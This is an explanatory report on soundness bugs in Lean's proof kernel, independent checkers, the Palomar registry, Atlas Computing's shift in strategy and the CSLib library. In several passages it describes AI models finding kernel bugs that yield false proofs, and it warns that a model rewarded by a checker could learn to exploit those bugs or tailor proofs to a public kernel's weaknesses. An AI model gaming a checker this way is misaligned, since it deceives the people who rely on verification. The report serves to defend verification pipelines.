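|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No check for stray variables in opaque definitions | Comparator |
| 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Unchecked parameters in nested types | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's models | An equality test whose answer depended on earlier questions | Nanoda and a new tool by Breitner |
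| 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's models | A wrong answer about whether something is a proposition | Probably Lean4Lean; nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's models | A counter in the runtime that could overflow | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda |

The equality bug came from a shortcut in how the kernel decides whether two expressions mean the same thing. The kernel's test never accepts different things as equal, but it sometimes fails to recognize that two expressions are equal. To save time, the kernel stored its positive results and chained them, so if A equaled B and B equaled C, it treated A and C as equal. This inference is mathematically valid, but it meant that the kernel could reject A and C as equal when it compared them directly, then accept them after comparing each with B. Selsam's models used this inconsistency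 to derive False. The FRO replaced the chain with a plain record of each pair, so the order of the comparisons no longer matters.

De Moura puts the kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, which people can read in full. But several of these bugs were missing checks, which a person reading the code can miss. The figure also leaves out code that the kernel depends on, such as the runtime and GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers. Older versions of GMP contain errors that can make Lean accept something false in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used one of these versions until August.

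Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, criticized how much Lean does in its kernel in a Machine Logic blog post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* He did not claim that Isabelle was immune to soundness bugs, since people have found them there too. The conversion of nested types supports his point. If Lean did the conversion outside the kernel and submitted only the result, a mistake in the conversion would be no more dangerous than a mistake in a tactic.

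The FRO left the conversion where it is and added checks around it. When the kernel generates the induction rule for a new type, it now checks the rule before using it. It also rejects numbers that would take up more than 128 MB, unless the user raises the limit. The FRO calls the check on induction rules "defense in depth", and it could catch some errors that nobody has found yet.

The FRO had now fixed eight soundness bugs in a month. The bugs were there before anyone looked for them with strong models, so finding them doesn't mean that Lean became less reliable over the summer. Lean is safer without them, but nobody knows how many others are left.

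### Do several kernels make an error very unlikely?

In January, de Moura told Lean users that if several kernels accept a proof, the chance of a bug affecting them all is "very low". Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* made the same argument in November, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another.

Suppose that each of two kernels wrongly accepts a given proof with probability 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the probability that both accept it is

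> 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third kernel would make it one in a billion. Independence here means that the second kernel is no more likely to fail on proofs that the first has wrongly accepted. Without independence, the second factor is the probability that the second kernel fails *given that the first one has*, which can be much higher than 1 in 1,000.

The August bugs give a rough idea of this second factor. Three errors led the official kernel to accept false proofs, and nanoda accepted one of the three. If that were typical, the two kernels would fail together about once in 3,000 proofs, more than 300 times as often as the first calculation suggests. Three cases are far too few to establish a rate. But if nanoda's errors were independent and had a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one in three cases would be about 0.3 per cent.

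Such overlaps have ordinary causes. Lean4Lean had the nested-type bug because its code for inductive types was translated from the official code. It is also written in Lean, so it depends on Lean's runtime, as the official kernel does. Nanoda shares neither the code nor the runtime, but its author had to implement the same complicated rules and could misread them in the same way.

Even if all errors were independent, an attacker could fool the checkers by trying many proofs, because only one has to succeed. The figure of one in a million is for a single proof written in good faith. At those odds, a million independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

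In its notes on the July fix, the FRO warned that a single proof could exploit the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in an external checker at the same time, as Kumar's did. A capable attacker could search for such bugs instead of relying on chance, so the frequency of errors on ordinary proofs is of very little use in estimating the risk. The risk depends on whether each kernel has a bug that the attacker can find and whether the bugs can be combined. If the attacker has a 1 in 5 chance of finding a bug in each kernel and can always combine them, two kernels fail together 1 time in 25 and three kernels 1 time in 125. Each extra kernel still reduces the risk, but by a factor of 5 instead of 1,000.

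An AI model could learn to exploit a bug in a proof checker without anyone asking it to. When the checker supplies the training reward, a proof that exploits a bug gets the same reward as a valid one. A model also makes far more attempts than a human author.

The FRO concluded from the July episode that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and that users must keep both kernels up to date. It is right about independent checking. Updating both kernels is good advice but would not have been enough in August, when nanoda accepted a false proof again. Running Lean4Lean as well would probably have caught that one, so the plan to ship several kernels with Lean is worthwhile. It will help most if each kernel is written from the rules of Lean's logic, without copying code from the others.

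Reviewers can also catch some false proofs. According to the LessWrong post, everyone who examined Kumar's disproof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could see that it was a cheat. But the post's author predicts that within a year a false Lean proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. The other party to the wager disagrees.

### Bugs outside the kernel: lean-zip and Fermat's Last Theorem

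A program with a Lean proof can also fail while the kernel is working correctly. In April 2026, Gopinathan, who later reported the Collatz bug, tested lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that Claude had written in Lean and proved correct. Gopinathan found two bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or damaged inputs.

The first bug was in the code that reads the structure of a ZIP archive. An attacker could prepare an archive that made the program run out of memory. The theorem about compressing and decompressing data remained true, but nobody had written a specification for the archive reader, so that code had not been proved correct.

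The second was a heap buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. In this kind of error, a program accesses memory past the end of a block, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of the program. The proof about lean-zip assumes that the runtime works, so it could not reveal the problem.

After bumbledraven (2026) posted the article about these findings to the forum Hacker News, one commenter objected that its title was misleading, because the author had found no errors in the code that Lean had proved correct. The commenter also stressed that the runtime is separate from the kernel. These are fair points in defence of the proof, but they matter less to someone whose program crashes. Companies do run software written in Lean. Amazon, for example, uses a Lean library in a service that lets companies analyse shared data while protecting individuals' privacy.

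The runtime and kernel also turned out not to be fully separate. The counter that Selsam's models attacked in August is part of the runtime and tracks a program's current uses of a piece of data. If it overflowed, Lean could release memory still in use. The official kernel runs on the same runtime, so on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the error could make the kernel accept a proof of False.

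The security company Trail of Bits found another kind of mismatch in September while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's editor marking a very short false "proof" of the theorem as correct. The company said the kernel was not at fault. The problem was in a function that extracts part of a text. According to the Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026), the definition Lean used to reason about this function disagreed with the code that ran. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the error. In the same month, Anthropic announced a genuine Lean proof of the theorem, which a reader relying on the editor's check marks could not have distinguished from the false one.

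These failures need different repairs. After a kernel bug, users have to recheck any untrusted proofs they accepted with the faulty version. Most runtime bugs leave the proofs valid, so developers only need to rebuild their programs with the corrected runtime. A missing specification is the hardest to notice, because a checker can't detect a requirement that nobody wrote. To fix it, the developer has to state the new requirement, change the program and prove that it complies. Conventional testing found what lean-zip's proofs had left out, so it makes sense to keep fuzzing verified software.

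### Palomar, a registry of verified results

In *Palomar*, a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao lists three things to check when judging whether a Lean project proves what its authors claim: that Lean accepts the proofs, that no one has cheated by adding axioms, and that the formal statement matches the authors' description of the result in words. He says this is hard for people who are not experts in Lean, and AI systems are producing many more such projects for them to assess.

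Palomar, a registry that Kim Morrison of the FRO launched in August 2026, is meant to do this work once and publish the outcome. For each result, it takes the claim from a fixed version of the source files, checks the proof with Lean, and publishes the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments. Because the version is fixed, authors cannot change the theorem after the check, and anyone can repeat the check later, for example when someone finds another kernel bug.

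A Palomar template for authors follows comparator's design. One short file contains the statement people are meant to read, and another connects it to the finished proof, which can be any length. A third file lists the declarations for comparator to compare. A reader of a million-line project can then concentrate on the first file and any definitions it uses.

Palomar does not keep old proofs working with new versions of Lean. Lean Pool, a similar project, does maintain the proofs it accepts and gives priority to results already in Palomar. Tau Ceti, the FRO's library of AI-written mathematics, goes further by combining contributions into a single body of work in which later proofs can use earlier ones.

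### Large AI proofs in autumn 2026

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof of several hundred thousand lines. De Moura told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that the proof had passed checks by members of the Lean community using kernels they had built themselves. This is stronger evidence than a pass from the well-known kernels alone, because a model can't tailor a proof to the weaknesses of a private checker it has never seen, as it could with nanoda, whose code is public. The private kernels could still be based on the same misunderstanding as the public ones.

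Mathematicians have continued to argue about whether OpenAI's theorem answers the original question. Checking the proof with more kernels can't settle this, because every kernel checks it against the same formal statement.

A larger case followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a central unsolved problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. According to the Hindustan Times, the FRO said the next day that it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof.

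There is good reason for confidence, since the FRO had by then fixed every kernel bug described above and added further safeguards. But the proof came from an AI system, and the summer's bugs matter most for such proofs. Outsiders could judge the FRO's statement better if every such announcement included the names and versions of the kernels that had accepted the proof, and whether any of them had been unavailable to the model.

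## Atlas Computing: specification tools and a change of strategy

Atlas Computing started out working on how to tell whether a theorem is the right one to prove. Checking a proof with more kernels can make people surer of the proof, but it doesn't solve that problem. Atlas published a plan for tools to help people write specifications, read them and find mistakes in them, and won a grant to build one. It then moved most of its effort to finding people who could start organizations to address other AI risks.

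### Two people and a list of goals

Atlas Computing formed in October 2023 to support Safeguarded AI, a research programme at ARIA with £59 million to spend over four years. When Atlas announced itself in April 2024, it had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term survival, and Protocol Labs, a software company. It had no office and only two staff, chief executive Evan Miyazono and software lead Daniel Windham. Miyazono had led research at Protocol Labs, where he worked closely with the ARIA programme's director, but Atlas had received no money from ARIA.

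Neither founder came from formal verification. Miyazono has a doctorate in applied physics. Windham had co-led software development and usability work on a systems integration toolchain for DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Daniel Windham*. His background suits a project about making difficult tools easier to use. To get expertise in proofs, Atlas advertised for a researcher and worked with the Topos Institute, a research nonprofit.

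The announcement contains six goals that outsiders can check:

- Define a first set of engineering and research problems with the Topos Institute.
- Bring together people and money to build tools that derive specifications from old code or plain language, and then produce a program and a proof.
- Organize a competition to forecast the toxicity of chemicals, modelled on CASP, a long-running contest in predicting the shapes of proteins.
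- Turn the software and toxicity projects into separate teams, as FROs or startups.
- Leave behind tools that help people review AI output, even if the larger plan stalls.
- Solve some of the practical problems of getting the ARIA programme's results into use before that programme ends.

Atlas set no deadlines for these. Miyazono had been more specific two months earlier, in a newsletter that listed four goals for 2024. Atlas would hold a conference for 200 people on AI with provable safety properties, and find funding and a leader for the toxicity competition. It would also persuade at least one government official to train more researchers in AI and formal verification, and convince NIST, the US standards agency, that provable safety belongs among its approaches to AI.

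### Why Atlas chose specifications

Atlas first thought the main obstacle was a shortage of specialists. In February 2024, Miyazono reported finding people at Amazon Web Services, DARPA and the National Security Agency who supported using AI to spread formal verification, and said that talent seemed to be the limit. A year later, *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following* (Miyazono, 2025) still described specialists as scarce but suggested that AI could soon make up for the shortage.

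If AI takes over the proofs, people will still have to decide what to prove. Atlas Computing planned for this from the start. *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, its short paper for policymakers, lists tools for writing and understanding specifications first. The paper contrasts them with ordinary coding assistants. In one experiment, GitHub's Copilot cut the time for a programming project by 55 per cent, and one user was glad to think less. In a 2022 study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. Atlas wanted tools that would make programmers think harder about what a program should do and leave the rest to the machine.

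Later research supports the claim that language models have difficulty writing specifications. AI4FM's *AI for Formal Methods* tested 30 models on 205 specifications in TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. The models had to write each specification from a plain-language description. At most 26.6 per cent of the results followed the grammar of TLA+, and only 8.6 per cent had the right meaning. The models had probably seen little TLA+ in training, given how often they got the grammar wrong, so these rates are weaker evidence about languages that are more common in training data. The gap between the two figures is more informative. A program can detect bad grammar at once, but the researchers could detect wrong meanings only by comparing the results with correct specifications, which someone specifying a new program would not have.

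*Verus-SpecGym* addresses the same difficulty with a benchmark of 581 tasks based on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An AI agent reads each problem in plain language and has to write a formal specification of it for Verus, a verification tool for Rust. Contest problems are a relatively easy test because their writers have already worked hard to make the wording unambiguous.

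But proofs were also still expensive in early 2024. Atlas cited an estimate that verified code in one project had cost about twice as much as comparable unverified code. So its focus on specifications was partly a bet that proofs would become cheap, and the AI-written proofs of 2026 suggest it was a good one. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, for example, is about the theorem's statement rather than its proof.

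Atlas went further and suggested that, with new tools, code with a specification and a proof need not cost more than code alone. People would need far less specialized expertise to design, build and audit a system. Maintenance would also become easier, because when a library that a program depends on changes, a tool could generate a new version of the program from the old specification. This could save a great deal for software whose underlying code changes often but which does the same job for its users. It would save little where the requirements keep changing, because a person would have to revise the specification each time.

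### From a document to a proved program

The paper proposes four kinds of tool. Someone who had all of them would work through these steps:

1. **Draft.** A language model reads a document or existing code and writes a formal specification.
2. **Review.** The tool explains the draft to a person, compares it with alternatives and points out unusual cases.
3. **Validate.** The person checks the specification against examples whose right answers are known, and corrects it.
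4. **Generate.** The system writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification, with little or no human help.

The source of a draft specification affects what can go wrong. Documents often describe only vaguely what somebody wanted. Code shows exactly what the program does, including its bugs, so a model that derives a specification from code may write a bug down as a requirement. The new program will then have a proof that it contains the old bug. Code is still useful when a company has lost the original documents, as long as someone who knows the program's purpose reads the specification.

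*Generative AI for Specifications*, from the verification company Galois, describes a more detailed version of the drafting and review steps. A model writes several candidate specifications, and a separate evaluation program examines them before a person sees any. The program might check that the requirements are consistent, since no software can meet requirements that contradict each other. It can also send the model new prompts to improve the candidates. This saves the reviewer from reading unusable drafts, but a consistent specification can still describe the wrong program.

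Examples can catch some of those errors. A test of a specification checks whether the right answer for one input follows from the specification alone. Unlike an ordinary test, it doesn't run a program, so people can use it before any program exists. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) describes using small tests of this kind to find gaps in AutoCLRS, a collection of textbook algorithms that AI agents had formalized. Swamy and Lahiri also used the method, which they call folklore, meaning that specialists have long known about it, to repair the gaps automatically.

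For the last step, Atlas and the Topos Institute preferred correct-by-construction synthesis, in which a system turns the specification into a program in stages, each of which has to preserve correctness. Mistakes therefore come to light at the stage where they happen. *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024), a talk on the two organizations' joint roadmap, presents this as better than the usual approach, in which a language model generates code token by token and a checker examines the finished program. But models have since produced verified programs with the usual approach, including the Lean version of zlib, so Atlas's plan doesn't depend on this choice.

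### A login rule with a hidden flaw

Suppose a company has the rule "lock an account after three failed login attempts in a row". To formalize it, we can write F for a failed attempt and S for one with the correct password, with the oldest attempt first. FFSF then means two failures, a success and another failure. A language model reads the rule and offers three drafts:

- **Total:** if the history contains at least three Fs, the account is locked.
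- **Latest:** the account is locked exactly when the last three attempts were all F.
- **Any run:** the account is locked exactly when FFF occurs anywhere in the history.

The reviewer writes down what should happen in a few cases, and the tool works out what each draft implies.

| History | Right answer | Total | Latest | Any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFF | Locked | Locked | Locked | Locked |
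| FF | Open | No answer | Open | Open |
| FFSF | Open | Locked | Open | Open |
| FFFS | Locked | Locked | Open | Locked |

"Total" has two faults. It specifies when an account must be locked but never when it must be open, so it leaves FF undecided, and a program that locked every account from the start would satisfy it. It also requires a lock after FFSF, where the failures were not in a row.

The "Latest" draft is dangerous because it reads almost exactly like the company's rule and gives the right answer in the first three cases. Under FFFS, however, it lets the correct password open an account that should be locked. An attacker could guess wrongly a thousand times and still get in on the first correct guess. A program that behaved like this could still have a valid proof that every kernel would accept.

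A reviewer who had considered only the first three histories would have approved "Latest". The tool can search for the shortest history on which "Latest" and "Any run" disagree, which is FFFS, and show it to the reviewer, who decides which answer is right. Someone who overlooked the case can usually judge it correctly once they see it.

This comparison finds only the places where drafts disagree, so a person has to notice anything they all omit. For example, the company's rule doesn't cover how a locked account reopens, and none of the drafts adds a way for an administrator to reopen one. With "Any run", a locked account stays locked forever, because nothing can remove FFF from its history.

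Once the reviewer has chosen "Any run", the system can generate the program, which might keep a counter and a lock. Each failure adds one to the counter, and each correct password resets it to zero. When the counter reaches three, the program sets the lock and never releases it. The proof relies on two facts that remain true after every attempt: the lock is set exactly when the history contains FFF, and while the lock is not set, the counter equals the number of failures since the last success. In this example the code is about as short as the specification, so the reviewer could have read either. For larger programs, the specification can be much shorter than the code, which leaves the reviewer less to read.

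### The tool that Schmidt Sciences funded

Atlas finished its plan quickly. In July 2024 Miyazono reported that Atlas had quietly released a report, written with Shaowei Lin of the Topos Institute, on AI tools for people who do formal verification. The simple demonstrations in the talk two months earlier had shown what existing language models could do without special tools. Atlas then signed a contract with Topos for Windham and Lin to build prototypes from the plan for the rest of the year. It also hired a product lead, Bogdan Stanciu, to find out what users needed, and Mishaal Lahkani to work on operations, communications and events.

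Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research, paid for a larger prototype. Its page *Evan Miyazono* describes the project as an AI tool for "generating, reviewing, and validating formal specifications for computer code". The tool covers the first three steps of the workflow but does not generate code or proofs. Atlas called it the Specification IDE, after the integrated development environments in which programmers write and test code.

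In March 2025, Miyazono explained that the tool would begin with plain-language descriptions of cryptography, and that he hoped to try the same framework on other kinds of policy later. Cryptography is a sensible place to start because its standards are precise and often include sample inputs with the correct outputs, which a tool could use to test a draft. But success there would reveal little about how well the tool would handle a hospital's privacy rules, because nobody has written down the right answers for those.

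Atlas had hired Jason Gross for the ten months of the grant, but by mid-April 2025 he had left to work on autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal statements. Miyazono described this as spinning Gross out early. Alexandre Rademaker joined part-time to work on the Specification IDE, and Lin, who had by then left Topos, returned briefly to work on it too. The Beneficial AI Foundation also joined the project. Atlas would make sure that the specifications were correct, and the foundation would make sure that the code met them.

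Atlas promised to share demonstrations on its blog and GitHub, and it began writing monthly updates for Schmidt Sciences. But Miyazono did not mention the Specification IDE in his next three newsletters (August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026). The ten months had probably ended by the last of these, since the first money from Schmidt Sciences arrived in February 2025. There is no public evidence of a finished release or a user study.

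The missing study matters more than the missing release because other groups can now write specifications with general-purpose models, whereas Atlas claimed its tool would help people *judge* them. Atlas could have tested this with little effort by giving engineers drafts with planted errors, like "Latest" in the login example, and counting how many errors they caught with and without the tool.

### Two departures that became a model

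Atlas had meanwhile taken on a project largely unrelated to software proofs. Miyazono wanted the processors that run AI to be monitored in a similar way to how international inspectors monitor nuclear material. In July 2024 Atlas brought in Mehmet Sencan for three months to prototype hardware that could enforce limits on how people use these chips. Early in 2025 the work moved to a new company, Earendil, with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Miyazono stayed on as an adviser.

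Atlas also paid Gross a salary and gave him a problem to work on, and he left to found the startup Theorem Labs. In both cases, Atlas supported a specialist for a few months, and a new organization took over the work.

This became Atlas Computing's whole strategy. In August 2025, it said it would make it easy for specialists to tackle neglected problems related to powerful AI, whether through a startup, a nonprofit, a think tank or a project inside an AI company. Miyazono published a list of possible organizations in November. In February 2026, Miyazono said Atlas was ready to carry out the plan and advertised for "field strategists".

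A field strategist works out which organization a problem needs and then finds someone else to run it. The general aim is AI resilience, Atlas's term for society's ability to withstand the risks from more capable AI. The list of problems ranged from theft of AI models to biosecurity and included about 20 in cybersecurity.

Miyazono and Atlas gave four reasons for the change:

- Verification and hardware governance need an organization the size of an FRO, which Atlas was not.
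- Many grantmakers complain that too few organizations have the knowledge, contacts and approach to solve the most important problems.
- Starting an organization takes skills that it needs only once, so one team can supply them to many founders.
- Most of these organizations need an experienced professional to run them, and don't need the risk-seeking young generalists whom venture capitalists look for.

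Atlas's small size is a convincing reason for its change of strategy. Schmidt Sciences gave Atlas $300,000, while the Lean FRO probably spends about twenty times that every year. A handful of part-time staff probably could not have built a specification tool for industry.

The complaint from grantmakers is weaker support, because a funder can regret that an organization doesn't exist without promising to pay for it. Atlas seems to know this. According to Atlas Computing's *Field Strategist*, a new hire should produce at least two written proposals within six months, each with a statement from experts that the solution is plausible and another from decision-makers that it would change what they do. The hire should also have introduced a possible founder to funders. Atlas had no comparable test for the Specification IDE, but if strategists collect these statements, it will find out early which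 of its ideas nobody wants.

Earendil and Theorem Labs are encouraging but limited precedents for Atlas's new strategy, because in both cases the specialist was already working on the problem before leaving to pursue it. Atlas now wants to choose the problem first and then persuade a professional to leave a secure job to work on it, which is harder.

### A programme for founders

By mid-2026 Atlas was also recruiting founders. Atlas Computing's *Incubated Founder* describes a programme in which a specialist spends between six months and two years turning a rough idea into a plan and a team, on a salary of $150,000 to $250,000 a year. The founder then asks a large donor, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), for an initial grant of around $10 million. Atlas does not guarantee the grant, but it promises to help founders find another job if no project works out.

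The first group of founders will work on the security of AI infrastructure. Atlas's examples are protecting models from theft and tampering, and showing that a data centre is running existing models rather than training new ones. The last is also called verification, but here the word means checking how someone uses hardware. None of the examples requires software with a machine-checked proof, although a founder could use such proofs.

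Atlas has also kept adjusting the fields it covers. Its earlier advertisement for strategists named cybersecurity, biosecurity and epistemic security (protecting people's ability to find out what is true). A later version, Convergent Research's *Field Strategist*, replaces biosecurity with data-centre security. Miyazono's writing had similarly broadened by August 2025. The Institute for Progress' *Evan Miyazono* lists his proposal for the US Defense Department to lead tests for "sleeper agents", AI models with hidden harmful behaviour.

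In its 2024 announcement, Atlas promised to look for new applications of its approach after making significant progress on software and toxicity. It moved to new problems without public evidence of that progress, and those problems don't have to involve specifications. A donor who supported Atlas in 2024 because of its argument for verification would need a different reason to support it now.

### Where the verification work went

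In August 2025 Miyazono became a research fellow at Convergent Research, the parent organization of the Lean FRO, and said that much of his work on verification and hardware would continue there. According to its website, Atlas Computing is designing an FRO with Convergent Research to build tools that generate and validate formal specifications. This would be a better-funded version of the Specification IDE project. There is no public evidence that the new FRO has funding, staff or a start date.

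Rademaker's work has produced more visible results. He became technical lead of CSLib, a Lean library of computer science. By February 2026, while still a researcher at Atlas, he had launched CSLib's website and a project to formalize an Amazon library for arithmetic with very large numbers.

Atlas also continued to hold meetings. In spring 2025 it brought together about 40 researchers, company staff and donors for a summit on guaranteed safe AI. In autumn 2025 it organized FMxAI, a conference on formal methods and machine learning. In a survey, 70 per cent of respondents said they would come again and highly recommend it to colleagues, but Miyazono didn't say how many people attended or responded. Atlas's accounts include a budget for another FMxAI in June 2026. These meetings may have helped the field more than any of Atlas's software, but a satisfaction survey doesn't measure whether they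 led to new projects.

### Staff and money in 2026

Atlas publishes accounts on a website for groups that share their finances. Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* shows that by spring 2026 it had raised $2.07 million and spent $1.90 million, which left $167,000. The largest sums came from these sources:

| Source | Amount | First gift |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank Donor Advised Fund | $805,000 | April 2024 |
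| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $360,000 | March 2025 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $300,000 | February 2025 |
| Protocol Labs | $250,000 | May 2024 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $170,000 | July 2024 |
| Amazon | $75,000 | February 2026 |

About 65 per cent of the total came through foundations and donor-advised funds that pass on other people's money, so the accounts do not show who originally gave it. The largest sum probably came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, since Miyazono reported in February 2024 that about $800,000 from it was on the way. Open Philanthropy also recommended a $100,000 grant to explore topics in AI safety and develop proposals, according to Good Ventures' *Atlas Computing*. Amazon's first gift arrived in the month Miyazono announced the work on Amazon's arithmetic library, but the accounts do not give the gift's purpose.

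Atlas wants to hire three to seven strategists at $140,000 to about $200,000 each, which would cost $420,000 to $1.4 million a year before benefits and travel. The $167,000 balance would cover less than five months of the lower figure. Atlas may have more money than these accounts show, because it became an independent charity in 2025 and can now receive grants directly. In February 2026 Miyazono was showing funders a draft budget, but Atlas has not announced a large grant for the new strategy.

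The staff is also small. The accounts list two team members, Rademaker and Tzu Kit Chan, who joined in 2025 as chief of staff and helped work out the new strategy. Miyazono is still chief executive but now divides his time between Atlas and Convergent Research. Schmidt Sciences lists Windham as chief technology officer. In its mid-2026 advertisement for founders, Atlas still described itself as very small. It was also recruiting strategists at the time, having first hoped to have some in place by January.

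### Goals and evidence

The table covers goals that Atlas or Miyazono stated between 2024 and 2026. "None found" means that no public evidence turned up, though some of the work may have happened privately.

| Goal | Stated | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Define research and engineering problems with the Topos Institute | April 2024 | Report released in July 2024 |
| Build tools that derive specifications from code or plain language | April 2024 | Grant from Schmidt Sciences in 2025; no finished release or user study found |
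| Build tools that generate a program and proof from a specification | April 2024 | None found, apart from demonstrations of existing models |
| Create separate teams for software and toxicity | April 2024 | Theorem Labs for software; a specification FRO still in design; none found for toxicity |
| Find money and a leader for the toxicity competition | February 2024 | None found |
| Hold a 200-person conference in 2024 | February 2024 | None found; a summit of about 40 people followed in 2025 |
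| Persuade an official to train more researchers | February 2024 | None found |
| Convince NIST to include provable safety | February 2024 | None found |
| Help to bring the ARIA programme's results into use | April 2024 | None found; the programme was planned to run for four years |
| Form an industry group on unreliable AI | March 2025 | None found |
| Supply specifications for the Beneficial AI Foundation's proofs | April 2025 | No result reported in Atlas's later newsletters |
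| Hire three to seven field strategists | Early 2026 | Still recruiting in mid-2026; no hires found |
| Help founders launch with about $10 million each | Mid-2026 | None found |

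## CSLib: a shared library for verified software

CSLib, the Lean library of computer science that Rademaker helps to lead, has more public output than the software Atlas Computing set out to build itself. Its white paper, *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), has eight authors from Amazon, Google DeepMind, the Lean FRO, Atlas Computing and several universities. They want CSLib to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics, and to let people prove things about programs written in ordinary languages such as Rust and Python.

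### Two projects with the same name

In June 2025 Fabrizio Montesi, of the University of Southern Denmark, started a Lean library of general definitions drawn from his research group's work. Amazon and Google DeepMind were backing another project, also called CSLib, and the two merged in August. According to the Zulip Chat Archive's *cslib* (2025), the shared code began with Montesi's because the companies' language for verified programs, Boole, was not yet public. Anyone who wanted to verify ordinary imperative code was told to wait for Boole. The steering committee announced the official launch on 20 February 2026 in *CSLib launch* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026).

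In *cslib* (Montesi, 2025), a discussion that Montesi opened before the merger, Shreyas Srinivas argued that computer scientists share fewer basic concepts than mathematicians do. Instead of one central library, he preferred a network of specialized libraries with a small common core. Ching-Tsun Chou pointed out that before proving anything about Turing machines, an author has to choose the alphabet, the number of tapes and other details that don't matter in the end. If two authors choose differently, one can't easily use the other's theorems.

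A central library can settle such choices once, but people who dislike the result can use or build another library. There are examples of both so far. Reservoir lists *Algolean*, an outside library of algorithms that builds on CSLib, while TCSlib is a separate library, based on Mathlib, that covers Turing machines and circuits.

### Who pays and who decides

Amazon and Google fund CSLib, according to Rademaker, who directs it at Renaissance Philanthropy, which also hosts the Mathlib Initiative. The amount is not public, and Renaissance Philanthropy's *Funds* does not list CSLib. In the founding slides, also titled *CSLib*, Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that the two companies had "expressed interest" in supporting two postdoc-level technical leads, hosted by universities or nonprofits. If the funding covers those two positions at the salaries Atlas offers its strategists, it would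 come to $280,000 to $400,000 a year, a small fraction of what the Lean FRO probably spends.

Public money also helps CSLib. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (Henson and Montesi, 2026), which describes the library's shared core, acknowledges grants from the European Research Council and the US National Science Foundation. It also calls the Lean FRO's early technical help "invaluable".

Atlas Computing's contribution seems to have been Rademaker's time. The white paper mentions Atlas only as one of his two affiliations. On 1 April, less than six weeks after the launch, Montesi accepted a change to the project's documents, *doc* (arademaker, 2026), in which Rademaker updated his affiliation to Renaissance Philanthropy. Earendil and Theorem Labs followed the same pattern.

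A six-member steering committee raises money and sets the library's overall direction. Three members have posts at Amazon and two at Google DeepMind, so these two funders have a great deal of say over that direction. Montesi is the only member with no post at either company. Clark Barrett, one of the three at Amazon, also co-founded the startup &Truth. The companies have less say over what enters the library day to day, because a separate team of maintainers, headed by Montesi, handles that. The white paper names four other maintainers: Rademaker, Sorrachai Yingchareonthawornchai of ETH Zurich, Chris Henson of Drexel University and Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO. The open-source licence also lets anyone copy the library and continue it without the companies.

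### Why AI provers might need it

AI systems can already prove hard mathematical theorems in Lean, but they work with the concepts that Lean's libraries contain. A model verifying a network protocol needs definitions of processes and messages before it can state what it must prove. Much of computer science is outside the scope of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Barrett and colleagues say that Mathlib has played a critical role in training AI provers, and they expect CSLib to supply similar data about software.

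In a May talk, also called *CSLib*, Barrett (2026) ties this to AI safety, calling reasoning about code "base camp" for that harder problem. He recalls that when he proposed formal verification at a 2023 workshop on the risks of generative AI, the response was silence. At a March 2025 summit on guaranteed safe AI, almost every talk mentioned it.

No published study measures whether CSLib makes AI provers better. The closest, *CSLibPremiseBench* (Ji, 2026), tests a preliminary step, in which a search program is given a CSLib theorem and must find the library facts that the original proof cites. Simple word matching put an average of 52 per cent of these facts among its first ten suggestions. A method that also used the library's structure did no better on this measure, but it was slightly better at placing a correct fact near the top.

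Ji did not test whether better search leads to more proofs. The benchmark also counts only facts named in the text of a proof, so it misses many of the facts used by `grind`, which CSLib relies on heavily.

The comparison with Mathlib is encouraging, but CSLib is still far too small to matter much as training data. Its definitions are probably more useful, because they give people and models a shared vocabulary for specifications. Claude's Lean version of zlib suggests that a model can do without this vocabulary on a single project. The library should help more when one verified program has to work with another. Someone could test this by giving the same model the same verification tasks with and without CSLib and counting the proofs it completes.

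### Computer science theory in Lean

CSLib has two parts, which its founders call pillars. The first is a collection of definitions and theorems about computation. One of the most widely used definitions is the labelled transition system, a set of states with labelled steps between them. The account lock specified in a tool like Atlas's could be one, with the values of the counter and the lock as its states and "wrong password", "login" and "refusal" as its labels.

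Suppose one program stores the full history of attempts and another stores only the counter and the lock. To show that they behave alike, we can look for a bisimulation. A bisimulation pairs their states so that whenever one program can take a step, the other can take a step with the same label, and the resulting states are also paired. If the starting states are paired, neither program ever admits someone the other would refuse.

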